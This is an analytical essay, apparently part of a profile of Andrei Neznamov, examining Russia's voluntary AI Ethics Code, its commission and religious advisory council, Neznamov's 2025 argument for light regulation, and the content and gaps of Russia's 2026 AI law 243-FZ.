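Neznamov was editor-in-chief of the AI Alliance's *White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), a book that answers 42 questions about AI for a general audience. Krainov of Yandex was its scientific editor. Only five of the 32 contributors, including Neznamov, worked for Sber, and the rest included a judge, doctors, psychologists and academics. They chose the questions using international documents, surveys (one by Sberbank) and problems that signatories had raised.

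The book opens with the trolley problem of whom a driverless car should hit if it cannot avoid a collision. Its answer is that all lives are equally valuable, so in practice programmers do not face the dilemma. They should make the car follow traffic rules and cause the least harm, without giving it the power to weigh risks to people ethically or to choose between ways of limiting the consequences.

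These instructions conflict in the case the question is about. Say that a car cannot stop in time and will hit three people if it stays in its lane, or one person if it swerves. To cause the least harm, it has to compare the two outcomes and swerve, but the instructions also bar programmers from building in that comparison. The best defence of the instructions is that such cases are very rare and that a careful car can nearly always brake earlier. Several experts in the book make this argument, and they may well be right about how often such cases happen. All four experts on this question work for organisations that develop driverless vehicles, and one calls a self-driving car "a priori moral".

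The answer on digital imitations of people is more practical and draws on recommendations that the Commission published in April 2024. Imitating a living person requires that person's explicit consent, and imitating a dead person requires the relatives' consent. Anyone who broadcasts an imitation should make it clear throughout that AI created it. The Commission also voted to involve psychologists in the question of how imitations of the dead affect the living. The answer describes this as a majority decision with 43% of the votes, although the regulations require more than half. Perhaps the members were choosing among several options and this one was the most popular.

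Some of the Commission's advice is weaker than what Neznamov proposed in 2017. His draft convention would have required that people know they are interacting with AI and agree to it. The Commission advises on its website that telling people is desirable but should not be a universal requirement, because doing so is sometimes unjustified and the use of AI is sometimes already obvious.

The book covers job losses, mass video surveillance, crime prediction, social rating and whether AI should apologise in public when it offends someone. None of the 42 questions covers what to do if an AI system escapes human control, the danger that was Neznamov's main reason for the draft convention. He may have changed his mind about that danger, or the surveys may have shifted the book's focus to problems that people already meet in daily life.

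### Religious advisers and the "national commission"

The AI Ethics Advisory Council connects the Commission with Russia's "traditional religions". The AI Alliance lists 30 council members, with Neznamov first, and most of them belong to the Commission. Five represent the Russian Orthodox Church or its institutions, one is a mufti and one is a rabbi. Buddhism, which Russians usually count as the fourth traditional religion, has no evident representative.

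The council's stated purpose, to ensure harmony between progress and "the spiritual foundations of society", fits the Code's clause on spiritual values. People can send it questions and suggestions about the moral side of technology. The alliance does not describe the council as having any power over signatories, so it probably matters more as a channel between Sber and the Church than as a check on developers. Its founding date is unconfirmed.

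In November 2026 Archpriest Alexander Abramov, a member of the council, said that the Church and Sber were cooperating through a "National Commission" on AI ethics, according to Radonezh. This is the body Neznamov chairs. The White Paper also calls it the National Commission and places it at the AI Alliance. Radonezh still called Neznamov chairman on 28 November 2026, although his second two-year term should have ended that summer. It is unconfirmed whether the ethics officers re-elected him.

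In February 2026, Putin created a separate commission on AI, which is part of the state, while Neznamov's commission belongs to a voluntary association. The presidential commission coordinates government agencies and analyses "key risks and threats" from AI, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard to newly created* (2026). Its members include the director of the FSB security service and German Gref, the chief executive of Sberbank. By mid-July it had held its second meeting, under a deputy head of the president's staff and a deputy prime minister, according to the Kremlin.

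### The case for soft law

Neznamov defended the voluntary approach when he became chairman in 2022. He said that companies and the government had to quickly find modern ways to regulate AI so that it would treat users fairly and impartially. He was pleased that Russia had become one of the leaders in "soft law" (written rules that no court enforces), because it had developed the Code and "the tools to monitor compliance with it". The claim about the tools was premature, because according to the same announcement, the Commission had just set up the working group that would write the compliance criteria.

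Speakers at the 2024 meeting said that soft regulation and self-regulation allowed the Russian industry to develop fast, especially compared with countries that had strict rules. The alliance's report contains no figures to support this. The effect would be hard to show in any case, because Russian AI companies also differ from foreign ones in their access to chips, money and staff.

Companies had their own reasons to like the Code. At the 2021 forum the head of MTS, Vyacheslav Nikolaev, said that business should limit itself without waiting for binding regulation. Krainov said that the Code would help developers avoid repeating old mistakes and let companies tell the public that "we are good". A company can say this once it signs, even if it does nothing else.

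Soft law can still work if signatories have something to lose, and participants at the forum disagreed about whether they do. Yakov Somov, who runs the education company Lektorium, argued that a start-up should pursue profit and leave ethical questions to the state and large corporations. Andrzej Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft answered that a company buying a product has to be sure it will do no harm. If large buyers insisted on this, a small developer would have a commercial reason to follow the Code. But Kommersant reported that Russian companies had no such ethical requirements for developers at the time.

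The state could supply a stronger incentive. Under the Code, membership may count in decisions about which organisations receive support, and Kommersant expected that compliance might become a criterion too. Expulsion from the register could then cost a company money. Linking support to the Code would also make it less voluntary, and the lack of a conflict-of-interest rule would become more serious because the chairman's employer competes with other signatories.

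In October 2023 Svetlana Zakharova, an official in the president's office, said that the next stage, beyond soft law, would be to certify AI systems for safety, trust and ethics, partly on a voluntary basis and partly on a mandatory one. In his 2025 article with Chache, Neznamov described the Russian model as a hybrid of statutes, ethical rules and technical standards.

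## His case for light regulation and the Russian AI law of 2026

On 16 October 2025, Neznamov, Chache and Daria Churilova, who all work for Sberbank, published *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, an article about the hybrid model. Much of it is a list of Russian laws, programmes and standards, and the argument for light regulation takes up only a few pages.

### The argument of 2025

Neznamov and Chache begin with trends abroad. They write that countries are cooperating more closely on AI and prefer flexible rules to a single law for every use of it. Regulators are paying special attention to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or sound), and more countries want its output labeled so that people can tell where it came from. Many countries have also adopted ethics codes and set up advisory boards to apply them.

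The argument against copying the EU, whose AI Act of 2024 covers the whole economy, rests mostly on a supposed preference for flexible rules. The evidence for that preference is thin. The paper doesn't count how many countries share it, and cites a Russian journal article from 2022, two years before the EU adopted the Act. The paper also mentions the Council of Europe's AI treaty of May 2024, which seems to be evidence against the preference, since it is binding and covers both public bodies and companies.

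They do not discuss any particular duty in the EU's Act or explain which ones Russia should avoid. This is a serious gap, because the Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and few on most others, which is roughly what the Russian government promised in the Concept of 2020.

Their terms make the contrast harder to follow. They call the Russian model "horizontal", a word that usually describes one set of rules for all sectors and so fits the EU better. Most of the Russian laws they list deal with one sector or problem, such as vehicles or medical software. In 2019 Neznamov used "hybrid" for a mix of planning documents and binding rules, with the EU as his ideal example, but in 2025 it stands for the three-part Russian model. The idea was already government policy. They trace it to a September 2023 session under Prime Minister Mishustin on making Russia a "comfortable jurisdiction"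 for developing safe AI.

### The three parts of hybrid regulation

| Part | Russian examples in the article | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Sandbox laws, registration of medical software, data anonymisation, rules for recommendation algorithms | Everyone the law covers |
| Ethical rules | AI Ethics Code | Organisations that choose to sign |
| Technical standards | A plan for 131 AI standards, a certification system called Intellimetrics | No company has to get certified |

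Russia had sixteen regulatory sandboxes running when the paper was written, mostly in transport and health. In one, Yandex can test cars with nobody inside and a remote operator at the Skolkovo innovation centre and in the town of Innopolis. In another, companies are testing driverless trucks on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg.

A law of July 2024 requires companies in a sandbox to insure themselves against harm to people and property. If someone is harmed, a commission investigates and gives an opinion on who was responsible. So if one of the trucks hit a car, the victim could claim from an insurer and rely on the commission's opinion. Neither rule would help a customer who received ruinous advice from a bank's chatbot operating outside a sandbox.

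Some of the other statutes are not especially light. Since 2023, websites that use recommendation algorithms have had to disclose this and explain the main parameters. Under a law of August 2024, the Ministry of Digital Development can require companies to anonymise personal data they hold and upload it to a state system, where the state uses it to build datasets. This burdens the companies that hold the data but helps AI developers.

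The paper gives ethics one paragraph. It describes the Code as non-binding and does not mention the commission that Neznamov chairs. It attributes his 2017 draft convention to a research centre, without adding that he headed the centre and co-wrote the text, and describes the draft as an attempt to start a discussion.

They mainly recommend a successor to the Concept, which expired at the end of 2024 with more than half of its provisions carried out. They argue that Russia will not get a comprehensive system of AI rules unless it systematically finds and removes legal barriers and agrees on where regulation is heading. They propose no new duties for developers. An association of AI companies, evidently the AI Alliance, had already drafted a new version of the Concept to run until 2030.

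### How well the argument holds up

The only figures they offer on whether rules hold developers back come from Russian surveys, in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. They reasonably conclude that developers do not regard regulation as a major obstacle. But the same figures give little support for removing more barriers, since 78% of developers did not report regulation as a major obstacle in 2023.

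The fall is also hard to interpret. The sandboxes may have helped, or other problems, such as getting chips under sanctions, may have grown until regulation seemed minor. There is no comparable survey from a country with stricter rules. Results from the sandboxes could be better evidence, such as how many products went on to ordinary use, how many people they injured, and how participating companies did compared with similar ones outside. The paper reports the number of sandboxes but none of these results.

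Several risks fall outside the statutes on their list. A person rejected by a credit model because of a foreign name could rely only on the Ethics Code and general law. The same goes for human supervision of important decisions. "Strong AI", his main worry in 2017, does not come up.

Sberbank has a large financial interest in these questions. Its chief executive, German Gref, expected AI to be worth 550 billion roubles to the bank in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025). He said an AI assistant generated loan offers, and that 96% of corporate borrowers had already received individual offers.

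The National Strategy, as revised in 2024, is meant to give developers more data, remove unjustified limits on large generative models and define how far developers are responsible for them. Neznamov and Chache report these aims with evident approval, and a bank that builds such models would gain from each of them. The draft successor to the Concept is also linked to the bank, because the first deputy chairman of Sberbank's board, Alexander Vedyakhin, chairs the AI Alliance's supervisory board, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). The bank's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and smaller developers would benefit as well, but it is a reason to want stronger evidence than one pair of surveys.

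### From the March bill to the July law

Russia had no general AI law when the article appeared. The authors mention that public discussion of a bill had begun in February 2025 but take no position on it.

On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill covering AI systems from development to use, according to the law firm BGP Litigation (2026). It set out duties for developers, owners of AI services and users (Soloviova, *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, 2026). Operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law. Federal bodies would also have checked the security of "trusted" models (Digital Watch, *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, 2026).

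Businesses objected strongly. In May the government revised the most disputed provisions and dropped the limits on which data developers could use for training, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The president's council on civil legislation had also criticised the original text, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late June compulsory labelling had also been dropped, and the drafters had postponed rules on copyright, liability for AI output and data centres, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

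The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Law 243-FZ, signed by President Putin, appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July. It has only 13 articles, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026). The original bill dealt with the entire AI market, while the final one dealt mainly with large foundation models, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The title also changed, from the "foundations of state regulation" of AI to "supporting the development" of it.

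### What Law 243-FZ requires

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The law covers one only if it can do a large number of intellectual tasks at a human level and has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The parameter threshold is low, since many models that run on a laptop exceed it.

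However, a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A specialised ten-million-parameter model that scores a bank's loan applications could affect millions of people and still fall outside the law's main duties, while a two-billion-parameter chatbot that writes birthday poems might fall under them.

The law also defines AI in general, much as the National Strategy of 2019 did. Neznamov had stressed that the Strategy's definition was not meant to be universal.

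Most of the duties start later than some early accounts implied. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) gives September 2026 as the start of the principal provisions. A more detailed legal summary, sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), gives that date only for the general organisational provisions.

| Date | What happens |
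|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | General organisational provisions take effect |
| 1 March 2027 | Rules on labelling, training data, notices to users and developers' duties take effect |
| 1 September 2032 | Transition ends for models already in use in sectors reserved for Russian AI |

From March 2027 the owner of a large model must make it possible to embed a warning in the images, audio and video it generates. Websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people mark what they post as AI-made. But sl.legal describes the labelling as voluntary, so someone spreading a fake video of a politician could leave the label off. Two bills from 2025 would make labels compulsory on AI-made video and penalise people who omit them, according to the law firm KKMP. A Duma committee moved the main bill forward in November 2025, but what has happened to it since is unconfirmed.

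Providers must also tell users who owns the rights to generated content and on what terms they may use it. Anyone who breaks the law is liable in principle, but as of early August the authorities had not set any penalties.

### Sovereign and national models

The law creates a privileged status for Russian models. In the June version, a "sovereign" model had to be developed entirely by a Russian company and run on infrastructure in Russia. A "national" model could include open-source components, but the key development had to be Russian, according to www1.ru. Under the final law, both kinds must have a Russian developer, process their data in Russian data centres, and comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". The Ethics Code has a clause similar to the condition on values, but the state can now enforce that condition by refusing the status.

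In return, the models can qualify for state support. Their developers may also train them on copyrighted works without permission if they have lawfully acquired a copy or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. A developer with the status could therefore use a newspaper's open website for free, but would first have to lawfully acquire a copy of any article behind a paywall. This rule must have returned to the text shortly before the Duma vote, since in June the drafters had left the question for later.

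The largest benefit may be protected markets, because the government can list sectors in which only sovereign and national models are allowed. If it listed power grids, for example, grid companies could not bring in new foreign models. They could keep a foreign model already in use on 1 March 2027 until September 2032, as long as its data remained in Russia. Lawyers examined the law's antitrust risks in a July 2026 note on the Association of European Businesses' website.

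Much of this depends on decrees. In August the government still had to approve the procedure for granting either status, the list of reserved sectors and the method for checking that models comply. A draft resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first decrees in the autumn. It is unconfirmed which decrees the government had adopted by early December.

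### The law and Neznamov's article

There are no known comments by Neznamov on the 2026 bill or the law, or statements by him from that year on labelling, liability or AI agents. He attended Sber's talks with the Church in November 2026, but Radonezh quotes only Vedyakhin and Archpriest Abramov. Any comparison of the law with his article is therefore someone else's interpretation, which he might dispute.

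On that reading, the law's treatment of Russian developers fits the article well. The law supports them first, sets few limits and leaves most ethical questions to voluntary rules. The article is less specific about labels. Its authors expected them to help people identify AI-made content and to reduce developers' legal risks. Voluntary labels do little to help people identify such content, because those who want to deceive are unlikely to use them.

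In their article, Neznamov and Chache list presidential instructions on liability going back to December 2021, and describe deciding who is liable for harm as necessary for progress with driverless vehicles. The 2024 rules cover only sandboxes, and the 2026 law does not settle who is liable outside them.

The law's protected markets fit less well with the case for light regulation. The authors praise international cooperation for promoting a "non-discriminatory business environment", but the law discriminates by the developer's nationality. It regulates Russian companies lightly and could shut foreign ones out of the protected markets. The revised National Strategy also calls for promoting Russian technology abroad, which may become harder if other countries impose similar restrictions.

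Sber would be a natural candidate for the new status, but it is unconfirmed whether it has applied. In July 2026 Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, defended a "sovereign AI stack" as a response to possible restrictions on foreign models. There is no record of Neznamov endorsing this view.

### How strict the rules should be

Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of the central bank, was the most prominent opponent of detailed rules in 2026. In May she called overregulation the main risk with AI at the moment, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She accepted that a law should define general concepts and encourage Russian models, but opposed detailed restrictions based on risks that, in her view, not everyone understood. A few days later the bank confirmed that it would rely on soft regulation in finance, according to its *AI in finance*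 (2026). Alexander Yushchenko, a senior member of the Duma's information policy committee, also wanted a law that was "reasonable, not prohibitive", according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026).

Nabiullina's argument is strongest where mistakes are small and reversible, because a regulator can wait, see what goes wrong and write a narrower rule. It is weaker where the first serious failure could do great harm. In 2017 Neznamov drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and included a presumption of danger in his draft convention.

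Others want binding protection. On 30 November 2026 the business daily Vedomosti reported that the president's Human Rights Council had proposed a legal ban on AI systems imitating friendly conversation with users, to protect children. Such a ban would address a harm that the new law's size threshold does not measure, but it would be difficult to draft because a homework tutor that praises a pupil is also being friendly. In a commentary, the news agency NIA-Federatsiya (2026) called for "preventive" legal protection against the risks of generative AI and welcomed a promise by Pavel Krasheninnikov, chair of the Duma's legislation committee, to make AI law a priority.

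AI agents, which carry out tasks such as purchases on a user's behalf, may be the first test of the light approach. In September the Duma deputy Anton Nemkin said that control over them would become a key question of technological security, particularly if they could use the internet on their own, but he opposed slowing development, according to Lenta.ru (2026). Kirill Tsarev, another first deputy chairman of Sberbank's board, said in November that the market needed to define rules for how agents work, according to ABN 24 (2026). Law 243-FZ does not settle whether the customer, the insurer or the model's developer should bear the loss if an agent cancels the wrong insurance policy.
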